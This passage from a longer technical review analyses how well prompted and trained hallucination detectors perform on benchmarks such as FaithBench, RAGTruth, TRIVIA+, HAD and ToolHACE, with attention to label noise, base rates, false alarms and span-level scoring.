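Nobody has reported how many of FaithJudge's correct verdicts depend on repeated errors. Someone could find out without new labels by checking whether each unwanted summary's error also occurs among the other nine summaries. If sensitivity were, say, 95% for repeated errors and 60% for new ones, the overall 81% would be a poor measure of how well the judge checks text.

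The ten models aren't independent either. When the judge assesses the summary by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the prompt includes the 70-billion version's annotated summary of the same article, and the two models could well share tendencies from their training. A stricter test would exclude summaries by all models in the same family from the prompt.

The labels might also help when the new summary repeats none of the annotated errors, because some articles are harder to summarise accurately than others. If eight of the nine annotated summaries contain unwanted errors, the tenth probably does too, so a judge could do fairly well on FaithBench by following the majority. Copying labels would have worked very badly on HaluEval if, as seems likely, the nearest neighbour there was usually the same item with the opposite label.

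The paper lacks two simple comparisons that would show how much this matters. In the first, a program would flag a summary whenever most of the other nine have an unwanted label, without reading any of the text. In the second, the judge would receive nine annotated summaries of other articles, which would show whether the examples need to come from the same source. Without the second comparison, the 15-point gain can only be attributed to detailed human annotations and shared source text together.

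For ranking models on a fixed set of articles, repeated errors aren't necessarily a flaw, because examples of common mistakes can help FaithJudge assess new summaries of the same article. But FaithBench's annotated summaries come from models of 2024 and earlier. If a newer model makes errors that no example covers, FaithJudge might give it too low a hallucination rate.

### Smaller gains on RAGTruth

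Tamber and colleagues repeated the comparison on RAGTruth. Each item in that dataset has answers from six models, so the judge received up to five annotated answers and assessed the sixth. The table gives balanced accuracies for o3-mini, with the FACTS prompt as the zero-shot version. In the last row, benign and questionable summaries count as hallucinated, which makes FaithBench harder than before.

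| Task | Zero-shot | FaithJudge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% | +4.6 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions from structured data | 75.1% | 85.1% | +10.0 |
| FaithBench, all 720 summaries on the leaderboard | 65.2% | 77.6% | +12.4 |

The gains on questions and news summaries probably better show how much same-source examples help on ordinary material, because those items were not chosen for being hard to judge. A zero-shot judge that already scores 80% has less room to improve, and five examples help less than nine.

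Tamber and colleagues' selection of items may also have limited the gains. They kept only items where at least one of the six answers contained a hallucination. When exactly one answer is faulty, the judge gets five sound examples before evaluating it, so following the majority would lead to the wrong verdict. The judge still improved on all three tasks, which suggests that it did more than copy the most common label.

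The annotated examples helped most with business descriptions. What counts as unsupported there may depend more on convention, such as how loosely a writer may paraphrase a customer's review, which the examples would show.

### Two leaderboards with different judges

Vectara uses FaithJudge to rank models on 511 items, 72 from FaithBench and 439 from RAGTruth. As of July 2025, Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) listed 46 models and named o3-mini with high reasoning effort as the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate at 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%, a difference of two responses.

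A different judge would have given quite different rates. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses and their own. These are the numbers of responses the judges flagged, out of 511.

| Responses by | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

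Maverick flagged about twice as many responses as Gemini, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination rate could be 6% or 14% depending on the judge. The ranking of the three models barely changed between judges. The judges also showed little sign of favouring their own responses, though three models are too few to rule this out. Both o3-mini and Maverick ranked Gemini first, and Gemini ranked o3-mini ahead of itself by two responses.

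FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models reversed six of the 45 possible pairs relative to the human annotations. Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses HHEM as its judge, reversed 16. Part of that difference may come from the articles, since FaithJudge ranked the models on the same summaries that people had labelled.

FaithJudge hasn't replaced HHEM. When Vectara later rebuilt its main leaderboard, it kept a commercial version of the trained detector as the judge, which DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists as HHEM-2.3. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The new leaderboard has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's announcement doesn't report how often HHEM agrees with people on texts of that length.

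FaithJudge would be hard to use on the new collection because of its size. With nine annotated summaries for each article, Vectara would need about 69,000 summaries. FaithBench has 750, and two or three people reviewed each one. Annotating documents that long would also take far more time. FaithJudge is worth the annotation work only when many models summarize the same few hundred texts, because the annotations can then be reused for every new model.

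### Checking live traffic

By contrast, a chatbot in daily use often has to answer questions about documents that no annotator has read. If a user uploads a contract, asks one question about it and expects an answer within seconds, there are no marked errors from that contract to show the judge. A developer could save annotated answers for documents that come up repeatedly, such as a company's returns policy. For everything else, the choice is between general demonstrations and a trained detector.

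Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues for trained detectors because language models are too slow and expensive to use as judges in live systems. It also warns of an "echo chamber" when a model judges the output of a similar one. Privacy can be another reason to use a trained detector. *MuninAI*, a research assistant that institutions run on their own computers, checks its answers with the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck because a hosted judge would send users' questions and documents off-site. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.950 on RAGTruth's question answering, the task closest to the assistant's own, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. All three figures are rough because the validation set had only 120 responses.

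On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues measured the same small detector's balanced accuracy at 50.14%, which is no better than guessing.

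## RAGTruth and TRIVIA+: when a trained model beats the prompt and when it does not

MiniCheck's training data is general, so it has no examples of the errors that a particular user's chatbot makes. A developer who has labelled answers from their own task can train a detector on those instead. In 2024, a detector trained on RAGTruth beat a prompted GPT-4 by 15 points on the same kind of data. In a 2026 retest on RAGTruth's question answering, a trained detector beat a newer prompted model by only four points. On TRIVIA+, a dataset with longer documents, the prompted model did better.

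### How annotators labelled RAGTruth

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 tasks to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2). Each task was to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, summarise a news article, or describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews. The researchers did not ask the models to make mistakes, so all the errors are natural.

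Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. The two agreed on whether a response contained an error 91.8% of the time, and on the exact words 78.8% of the time. They found errors in 29.1% of the answers to questions, about 30% of the summaries and 68.6% of the business descriptions.

Some of the labels follow conventions that a careful reader might not guess. Models sometimes treated an empty field in the business data as a "no". The annotators marked this as a hallucination, because the data uses an explicit "False" or "No" when a business lacks something. They also marked details that may well be true but aren't in the source, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards. A detector can learn such conventions from thousands of training examples, but a prompt has to state them, as Niu and colleagues' prompts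 did for empty fields.

### The results of 2024 and 2025

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to list the unsupported spans in a response, and counted the response as flagged if the model listed any. They compared the fine-tuned model with prompted models on 2,700 held-out responses, 900 for each task. These are the response-level scores in percent.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo, prompted: precision | Recall | F1 | Llama 2 13B, trained: precision | Recall | F1 |
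|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Business descriptions | 64.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 88.1 |
| News summaries | 31.5 | 97.6 | 47.6 | 64.0 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| All | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo missed few errors but raised too many false alarms. The test set has 160 hallucinated answers to questions, according to Yamada and Arase (2025), *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*. GPT-4 Turbo caught about 145 of them but flagged roughly 290 of the 740 sound answers. The trained Llama caught 122 and flagged about 76 sound answers.

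A fine-tuned detector's score can vary widely with the random seed used in training. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained Llama 2 detectors on RAGTruth five times at each of two sizes, 7B and 13B, changing only the seed. Four of the 13B runs averaged an F1 of 78.8%, almost exactly the original result, but the fifth failed and scored 41.4%. One 7B run also failed, giving empty output on every example they inspected. The other four averaged 74.8%, but the scores varied so much that the gap between the two sizes could be due to chance.

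Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect, the encoder that labels each token of an answer, on the same data and reached similar accuracy with a far smaller model. The larger version has 396 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 2 13B, and checks 30 to 60 examples a second on one GPU. Its F1 was 79.2% overall and 70.2% on questions. At the span level it scored 58.9%, compared with 52.7% for the trained Llama and 28.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. It did worst on summaries, missing 44% of the faulty ones. Every RAGTruth example fits within its input limit of 4,096 tokens (the longest has 2,632), but many contracts and reports wouldn't.

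### The retest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Chen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, tested the same detectors on RAGTruth's questions and on TRIVIA+, a dataset they built. TRIVIA+ takes its questions and source texts from five existing collections, including one about Covid research and one whose questions require counting or arithmetic. Three models generated the answers: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed large commercial model. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% contained a hallucination.

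The sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, while the longest in RAGTruth's question-answering data has 2,800. The long sources made labelling hard. In training rounds, annotators working alone chose the right label only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each sentence and took the majority.

One detector is a Mistral-7B trained separately on each dataset, so both tests are in-domain. The other three are Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different prompts. All scores are in percent.

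| Detector | RAGTruth questions: precision | Recall | F1 | TRIVIA+: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, zero-shot | 48.2 | 85.6 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude, few-shot | 49.0 | 87.5 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Claude, rewritten prompt | 37.3 | 96.3 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 82.6 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 64.4 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 77.2 | 66.3 |

On RAGTruth, Mistral's F1 is 4.3 points higher than few-shot Claude's, but this lead is uncertain. As on HaluEval, Chen and colleagues chose Mistral's cut-off using the test answers, and with only 160 hallucinated answers, a gap of this size could be due to chance. The ranking also reverses on balanced accuracy, where few-shot Claude scores about 84% to Mistral's 81% because it misses fewer hallucinations. F1 gives more weight to Claude's false alarms than balanced accuracy does, because they outnumber the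 hallucinations Claude catches.

On TRIVIA+, the scores imply that zero-shot Claude caught 184 of the 224 hallucinated test answers and raised about 122 false alarms, while Mistral caught 173 and raised about 125. Mistral was slightly worse on both measures despite the favourable cut-off.

One likely reason is that Mistral had less training data. After Chen and colleagues set aside the test and validation sets and dropped the longest examples, about 1,700 examples were left for training, compared with about 4,000 for RAGTruth's questions. Those 1,700 also covered five kinds of questions instead of one.

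### Misjudged cases as demonstrations

On RAGTruth, the three demonstrations, chosen at random from cases Claude had misjudged, helped it catch three more hallucinations with hardly any change in false alarms. On TRIVIA+, Claude caught six more hallucinations but raised about 13 more false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also tested the prompts on Dolly, a set of 100 questions with answers from seven models. F1 barely changed there either, falling from 65.1% to 64.6%, even though Claude flagged many more answers. Sensitivity rose from 66% to 75%, and the share of sound answers that Claude flagged rose from about 27% to 43%.

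Demonstrations chosen from a model's own mistakes can show it cases it can't yet handle, but they are also more likely than average to be mislabeled, because some apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Suppose a model judges 75% of cases correctly, about Claude's accuracy on TRIVIA+, and 5% of the labels are wrong. In 1,000 validation cases, its verdict will differ from the label about 238 times because the model is wrong and about 38 times because the label is wrong. A demonstration drawn from these 276 cases therefore has a 14% chance of having a wrong label, nearly three times the rate in the whole set.

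A hard example can be difficult to learn from even when its label is correct. In one example from the TRIVIA+ annotation guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The article quotes Docter without giving his job title, so the right label is "not mentioned". A model that sees only the label can't tell whether the problem is the job title or the way the answer paraphrases the quotation, and it might become stricter about everything. Seo and colleagues avoided this by adding written reasoning to each of their nine demonstrations, but Chen and colleagues don't mention doing so.

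Choosing examples at random from the model's mistakes can also leave the labels unbalanced. Zero-shot Claude raised about six false alarms on RAGTruth for every hallucination it missed, so three examples drawn this way could easily include no hallucinated answer. But there was no comparison with easy or randomly chosen cases, so it's possible that no set of three examples would have helped.

### Letting a tool rewrite the prompt

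The prompt that Anthropic's tool rewrote raised F1 slightly on HaluEval but lowered it by nine points on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, Claude caught 14 more hallucinations with the new prompt but also raised about 113 more false alarms.

The procedure Chen and colleagues describe does not test the new prompt on labelled cases before adopting it. A developer who ran both prompts on a few hundred validation answers would have seen the extra false alarms and could have kept the old prompt.

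### Long articles

The next table shows F1 on TRIVIA+ by the length of the source text.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, zero-shot | 71.2% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Claude, few-shot | 71.1% | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| Claude, rewritten prompt | 70.1% | 72.5% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 72.5% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors degrade sharply on long contexts, but for zero-shot Claude the drop may have little to do with length. Hallucinations are rarer among answers with long sources (27.8%) than among those with short sources (40.0%). If Claude's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both, this difference alone would lower its F1 from about 73% to 64%, which is as large as the actual drop.

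The same calculation explains less than half of Mistral's 22-point drop. Mistral does seem to be worse at checking long texts, perhaps because Chen and colleagues removed the longest 16% of its training examples. On short texts it did about as well as Claude.

Few-shot Claude scored 2.7 points lower than zero-shot Claude on the long texts. Each demonstration adds another source text, which may have made the prompt distracting. But only about 200 of the 645 test answers have such long sources, so the gap could also be due to chance.

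### Wrong labels in training and testing

Real training labels often contain more mistakes than the labels in a carefully checked benchmark. To measure the effect of these mistakes, Chen and colleagues made about 15% of the TRIVIA+ training labels wrong, either by flipping them at random or by using votes from annotators who had disagreed with the majority. In another version, they used labels from the zero-shot prompted judge, which is right about 75% of the time.

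Mistral's F1 fell from 66.3% to between 63.1% and 64.3%, while few-shot Claude stayed between 68.5% and 69.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute Claude's stability to its using only a few labelled examples. But with 15% of the labels flipped, about a third of the cases that Claude appears to misjudge would be mislabelled, so most sets of three demonstrations drawn from those cases would include at least one wrong label. If these wrong labels hardly affect the score, Claude probably wasn't learning much from the demonstrations.

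Wrong labels can distort results more when they are in the test set. When Chen and colleagues graded the detectors with the judge's labels instead of the human ones, few-shot Claude's F1 rose from 69.2% to 92.9%, while the trained Mistral's rose from 66.3% to 70.8%. Few-shot Claude makes many of the same mistakes as the judge, so those mistakes counted as correct. A developer who tested detectors this way would think few-shot Claude was 22 points better than Mistral, when the real difference was about three.

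### Newer detectors on RAGTruth

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and trained detectors have improved too. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth. They then trained another copy of Qwen to write hallucinations that were hard for the detector to catch, and trained the detector further on these. The table compares their results on RAGTruth's questions with the earlier ones, in percent.

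| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: GPT-4o, verdict only | 32.6 | 88.1 | 47.6 |
| Prompted: GPT-4o with reasoning | 51.0 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Prompted: DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 45.9 | 86.2 | 59.9 |
| Prompted: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, few-shot | 49.0 | 87.5 | 62.8 |
| Trained: Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| Trained: LettuceDetect, large | 65.9 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Trained: Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
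| Trained: Qwen2.5-7B with extra round | 76.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 |

Chen and colleagues' Mistral is one of the weaker trained detectors. The best one scores nearly 15 points higher than few-shot Claude, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering improved its F1 by almost 15 points, far more than three demonstrations improved Claude's.

On summaries, however, GPT-4o with reasoning scored 74.6%, ahead of the best Qwen detector at 72.5% and LettuceDetect at 59.7%. Yamada and Arase found an even larger gap with a trained encoder of only 125 million parameters. The encoder slightly outscored a prompted GPT-4o over all three tasks (69.5% to 68.8%) and took 0.03 seconds per case instead of 2, but on summaries it scored 41.4% to GPT-4o's 63.6%. They suspect that comparing a long document with a short summary in detail is too difficult for such a small model.

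*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models on finding the exact words that are wrong. GPT-5 had a span-level F1 of 42.9% and o3 51.8%, both below LettuceDetect's 58.9%. Dong and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with hints from a larger model, and it reached 63.3%. GPT-5 found 71% of the text that the annotators had marked, but only 31% of what it flagged was marked. The summary prompt printed in the paper has no demonstrations and doesn't explain RAGTruth's conventions, so GPT-5 may have flagged details that the annotators chose to accept. It may also have found errors that they missed.

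### Errors that the annotators missed

RAGTruth's labels seem incomplete. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. They also relabelled almost the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before.

The new labels reverse the ranking of trained and prompted detectors. On the 408 responses, LettuceDetect had a precision of 92% but a recall of only 23%, for an F1 of 37.1%. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, had a precision of 86%, a recall of 63% and an F1 of 72.7%. LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels, so it probably learned to accept the kinds of errors that the first annotators did not mark. It was still better at locating errors, with a span-level F1 of 23.5%, compared with 8.1% for GPT-4o mini.

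The original annotators often agreed with each other, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the tenfold increase in marked spans. The new annotators probably also applied a stricter standard. In the wider relabelling, as with ClearFacts, a language model selected the labels for people to review, and this could favour prompted detectors.

Trained detectors therefore lead on RAGTruth partly because they have learned to predict what its annotators would mark. This is useful to a developer whose own annotators apply the same standard as the detector's users, but less useful to one who wants to catch every unsupported detail and has only RAGTruth's labels to train on.

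### If only 3% of answers are wrong

Hallucinations may be much rarer in a live system than in these test sets. Even in RAGTruth, GPT-4 made errors in only 48 of its 989 answers to questions. Chen and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how the detectors would do if 3% of answers were hallucinated.

The first step is to find the share of hallucinated answers in their RAGTruth test, $\pi$, from each detector's accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$. The detector's mistakes, $1-A$ of all its verdicts, consist of missed hallucinations, $\pi(1-R)$, and false alarms, $\pi R(1-P)/P$. Therefore

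$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P}$$

Few-shot Claude's accuracy was 81.1%, so $\pi$ is 0.189/(0.125 + 0.911), or 18.2%. Mistral's accuracy of 87.4% gives 0.126/(0.300 + 0.387), or 18.3%.

Dividing the false alarms by the share of sound answers, $1-\pi$, shows that Claude flagged 20.3% of the sound answers (0.182 × 0.911/0.818) and Mistral flagged 8.7% (0.183 × 0.387/0.817). Applying these rates to 10,000 answers, 300 of them hallucinated, gives the following results.

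| | Claude, few-shot | Mistral-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers caught, out of 300 | 263 | 210 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 9,700 | 1,969 | 844 |
| All flagged answers | 2,232 | 1,054 |
| Precision | 12% | 20% |

A person reviewing the flagged answers would read between eight and nine of Claude's to find one real hallucination, compared with five of Mistral's. Claude would catch 53 more hallucinations than Mistral, but with about 21 extra false alarms for each additional one caught. That could be acceptable for medical advice but probably not for restaurant descriptions.

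Yamada and Arase's results show a similar effect in real data. In question answering, GPT-4o's F1 was 68.7% on Llama 2 7B's answers, 52 of which were hallucinated, but 14.3% on GPT-3.5's answers, only five of which were hallucinated.

The estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A stronger chatbot may make subtler errors, which Niu and colleagues found harder to detect, so both detectors could catch fewer errors than the table shows. But some of the false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. If half of few-shot Claude's false alarms were real errors, its false-alarm rate would be about 11% instead of 20%.

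Mistral has another advantage here because it gives each answer a score. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 when 18% of answers were hallucinated. A developer expecting 3% could raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms. The study's Claude prompts return only a verdict, so there is no cut-off to adjust.

False alarms matter even more when software acts on them without a human check. Mulakkayala and colleagues built a system that removes or rewrites unsupported claims in flagged answers. Their detector wrongly flagged 176 answers, and the system edited 83.5% of them.

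## HAD and ToolHACE: naming and locating the error

Correcting an answer automatically requires locating the words to change, and an editor also wants to know what is wrong with them. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on both locating and naming errors, most of which had been inserted by editing. In both papers, small models trained on the same kind of data beat much larger prompted models by a wide margin. On ToolHACE, the prompted models found nearly all the errors but also flagged about a third of the correct answers.

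### Why a span is harder than a verdict

An encoder such as LettuceDetect locates errors by labelling every token, while a generative model has to describe their location in its output text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways of doing this: copying the whole text with tags around the errors, giving each error's start and end character positions, and quoting the wrong words. All three can fail, because models tidy up text as they copy it, count characters badly, and may quote a word that occurs several times. When the task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 82.8% with tags but 27.7% with character positions.

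Where an error begins and ends is also partly a matter of judgment. In the footbridge summary, for example, the error could be marked as "six weeks" or "take six weeks". ToolHACE counts a predicted span as correct only if the text it shares with the annotated span is at least 75% of the text the two spans cover together. If the annotated span is "six weeks" and a detector marks "take six weeks", the overlap is 64%, so the detector gets a missed error and a false alarm instead of partial credit.

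People often disagree about which span of text contains an error. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation of translation errors matched each other with an F1 of only 0.43. Four language models matched the human annotations with an F1 of 0.16 to 0.18.

A detector can locate an error correctly but name the wrong type. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a detector with a span-level F1 of 0.689. Its F1 fell to 0.585 when it also had to choose the correct category from three, and to 0.468 when it had to choose the correct subcategory from 13.

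### HAD's eleven types of error

Xu and colleagues sort hallucinations into eleven types.

| What the output conflicts with | Types |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Doing a different task; breaking a requirement, such as a word limit |
| The input | Contradiction; unsupported addition; omission |
| Itself | Self-contradiction; repetition or broken structure |
| Known facts | One wrong fact; several facts wrongly connected |
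| Nothing on record | An invented person or thing; an invented claim about a real one |

The definition is broad: a summary that repeats itself counts as hallucinated even if the article supports every word.

To make training data, the researchers gave GPT-4o correct outputs from tasks such as summarising, dialogue and school maths, and told it to insert one error of a given type into each. GPT-4o then checked the altered outputs against written criteria and passed 82%. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 90,000 examples. For each output, the trained models give the type of error, the wrong words and a correction.

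The test set, HADTest, came from the same synthetic data. Two annotators checked each of 1,240 altered outputs, and only 66% met the criteria. The researchers repaired some of the others, which brought the total to 1,124 hallucinated outputs, and then added 1,124 sound ones. Nobody checked the training examples by hand, so about a third of the altered ones may be flawed.

The prompted models received definitions of all eleven types and two fixed demonstrations, one with a hallucination and one without, so at least ten types had no example. These models weren't tested zero-shot, so the results can't show whether the demonstrations helped. All scores are percentages.

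| Model | Accuracy, hallucinated or not | Accuracy, exact type | Span-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two demonstrations | 63.1 | 40.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, two demonstrations | 60.2 | 29.8 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two demonstrations | 58.5 | 39.7 | 48.2 |
| HAD-7B, trained | 87.5 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| HAD-14B, trained | 89.1 | 83.1 | 76.0 |

A program that labeled every output as sound would score 50% in both accuracy columns. GPT-4o scored lower, at 40.3%, apparently because it flagged many sound outputs. It seems to have flagged roughly two thirds of them, judging by its average recall over the twelve labels (46.6%). These false alarms don't affect the span-level score, which covers only hallucinated outputs. That may be why GPT-4o is closer to the trained models on that score.

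HAD-14B was best at spotting repetition and broken structure, with an F1 of 89.7%. It scored only 35.9% on single wrong facts and 26.9% on wrongly connected ones, often passing them as sound. Adding a retrieved Wikipedia passage raised the second figure to 52.2% but the first to only 37.8%. (The results by type imply an overall accuracy of about 76%, not the 83% in the main table, so they may come from a different run.)

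GPT-4o inserted the errors in both the training and the test data, so the trained models may have learned the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o makes on request. To give some idea of how much this matters, the next table uses other test sets to compare GPT-4o with HAD-14B-Binary, a version trained only to classify outputs as hallucinated or not, the step before marking and correcting the error.

| Test set | Errors | HAD-14B-Binary | GPT-4o |
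|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | induced | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | induced | 82.2% | 73.6% |
| HaluEval, summaries | induced | 84.6% | 71.4% |
| HaluEval, general requests | natural | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| FaithBench (balanced accuracy) | natural | 57.7% | 56.3% |

The trained model led by 6 to 13 points on induced errors, but on natural errors it trailed on one set and barely led on the other. Xu and colleagues say that synthetic data can't capture the full variety of natural errors. Each of their training examples also contains one wrong span, whereas a real answer may contain several.

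### Checking an answer against a tool's reply

ToolHACE is about assistants that call tools, such as a weather service or a database, and then write an answer from what the tool returns. Suppose a user asks when the footbridge repairs start and what they cost, and the tool returns "March" and "340000". The five classes would look like this:

| Class | Example answer | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The repairs start in March and cost £340,000. | 5,252 |
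| Answer mismatch | The repairs start in May and cost £340,000. | 1,196 |
| Overgeneration | The repairs start in March, cost £340,000 and take six weeks. | 2,316 |
| Missing tool | The repairs start in March and cost £340,000. Shall I book you a taxi? (There is no booking tool.) | 1,521 |
| Undergeneration | The repairs start in March. | 1,321 |

Undergeneration has no wrong words to mark, so it doesn't count towards the span-level scores.

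Ivanov and colleagues started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues with tool calls. They created most errors by having a program or a language model edit either the answer or the tool's reply. If the edit changes "March" to "May" in the reply, the unchanged answer becomes wrong. They also collected natural answers from four small models, but they don't report how many of these are in the test set.

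Language models labelled the natural answers. GPT-4o settled some of the labels, even though it is also one of the detectors tested. Three models then reviewed the test labels, and the researchers kept the 11,606 items where at least two accepted the label. People who checked 500 items agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the class.

These are the main results as F1 scores, in percent. PsiloQA contains natural errors in answers to questions. Glaive is another set of tool dialogues, to which the researchers added errors in the same way.

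| Detector | Span level | Response level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 65.79 | 64.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, zero-shot | 65.51 | 64.50 |
| Kimi 2.6, zero-shot | 67.84 | 65.90 |
| GPT-4o, five demonstrations | 66.10 | 63.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, five demonstrations | 63.55 | 55.25 |
| Kimi 2.6, five demonstrations | 67.15 | 63.56 |
| ModernBERT-base, trained on ToolHACE | 65.51 | 94.60 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 78.95 | 95.40 |
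| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.28 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on PsiloQA | 44.04 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on HAD's data | 34.29 | 65.47 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on Glaive | 47.26 | 55.96 |

### Where the prompted models lose points

The response-level score is the average of four F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for each class with marked spans. The scores for the hallucinated classes are consistent with a yes-or-no test that mixes the answers of one class with all 5,252 correct answers. On such a test for answer mismatch, a detector that flagged everything would score 31.3%, the same score as one encoder that flagged nearly everything.

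This makes it possible to estimate the false alarms. If a detector catches all $N$ hallucinated answers in a class and raises $F$ false alarms, then

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2N}{2N + F}$$

Kimi's F1 on answer mismatch is 55.8%, and $N$ is 1,196, so $F$ is at most about 1,900, or 36% of the correct answers. $F$ would be smaller if Kimi missed any errors. Fitting all four scores suggests that Kimi flagged about 34% of the correct answers and missed 4% of the errors. For the trained Qwen, the same calculation gives about 3% and 2%. Nearly all of the 30-point gap therefore comes from false alarms.

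The prompt may have caused some of these mistakes. It classifies an unsolicited offer at the end of an answer as a missing-tool error, but the final dataset also contains correct answers that end with offers, because the tools in those dialogues can do what the assistant proposes. A model that followed the prompt could easily flag these answers. The prompt also lists invented facts under missing tool, while the dataset puts them under overgeneration. The trained models could learn the dataset's distinctions from 37,135 labelled examples.

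Kovács and colleagues also found that prompted models raise too many false alarms. When checking code changes, two very large models often marked correct new lines as fabricated, and neither exceeded a span-level F1 of 0.22. The researchers' own 2-billion-parameter detector reached 0.602, but the errors in its training data had been inserted in the same way as those in the test.

ToolHACE computes its span-level score only on hallucinated answers whose type the detector named correctly. False alarms on correct answers therefore don't affect the score, and each detector is graded on a different set of answers. On this measure, the trained ModernBERT is no better than zero-shot GPT-4o, while Qwen scores 11 points higher than Kimi.

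### Demonstrations and structured output

In the results table of *ToolHACE*, five demonstrations raised GPT-4o's span-level score by 0.3 points and lowered Kimi's by 0.7 and GPT-5.4-mini's by 2.0. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that few-shot prompting sharply reduced span-level scores for every model. The text may describe an earlier set of results, since it also gives the best trained model a span-level score of 79.28, where the table has 78.95.

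The clear loss was at the response level, where GPT-5.4-mini fell from 64.50% to 55.25%. By the same estimate as before, the share of correct answers it flagged rose from about a third to about half.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the demonstrated output patterns instead of checking the answer carefully. They report that the models often repeated the tool call or its reply and broke the required format. These failures could cause serious problems when software has to read the output, but they don't explain the extra false alarms unless the scoring program counted unreadable replies as flags.

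The mix of labels is a simpler explanation. The prompt had one demonstration per class, so four of the five showed an error, and the paper lists the correct one first. The majority-label and recency biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 would both make a model flag more answers. GPT-4o and Kimi changed much less, so the effect would have to vary between models. Repeating the test with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated demonstrations would help show whether the label mix is the cause.

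Demonstrations have had mixed effects on other structured tasks. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark and classify errors in 84 texts, such as weather forecasts, written from data. Five demonstrations raised Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.21. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's score to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's to 0.20. They recommend detailed guidelines and advise against examples, which they suspect distract the model because they are long and complex.

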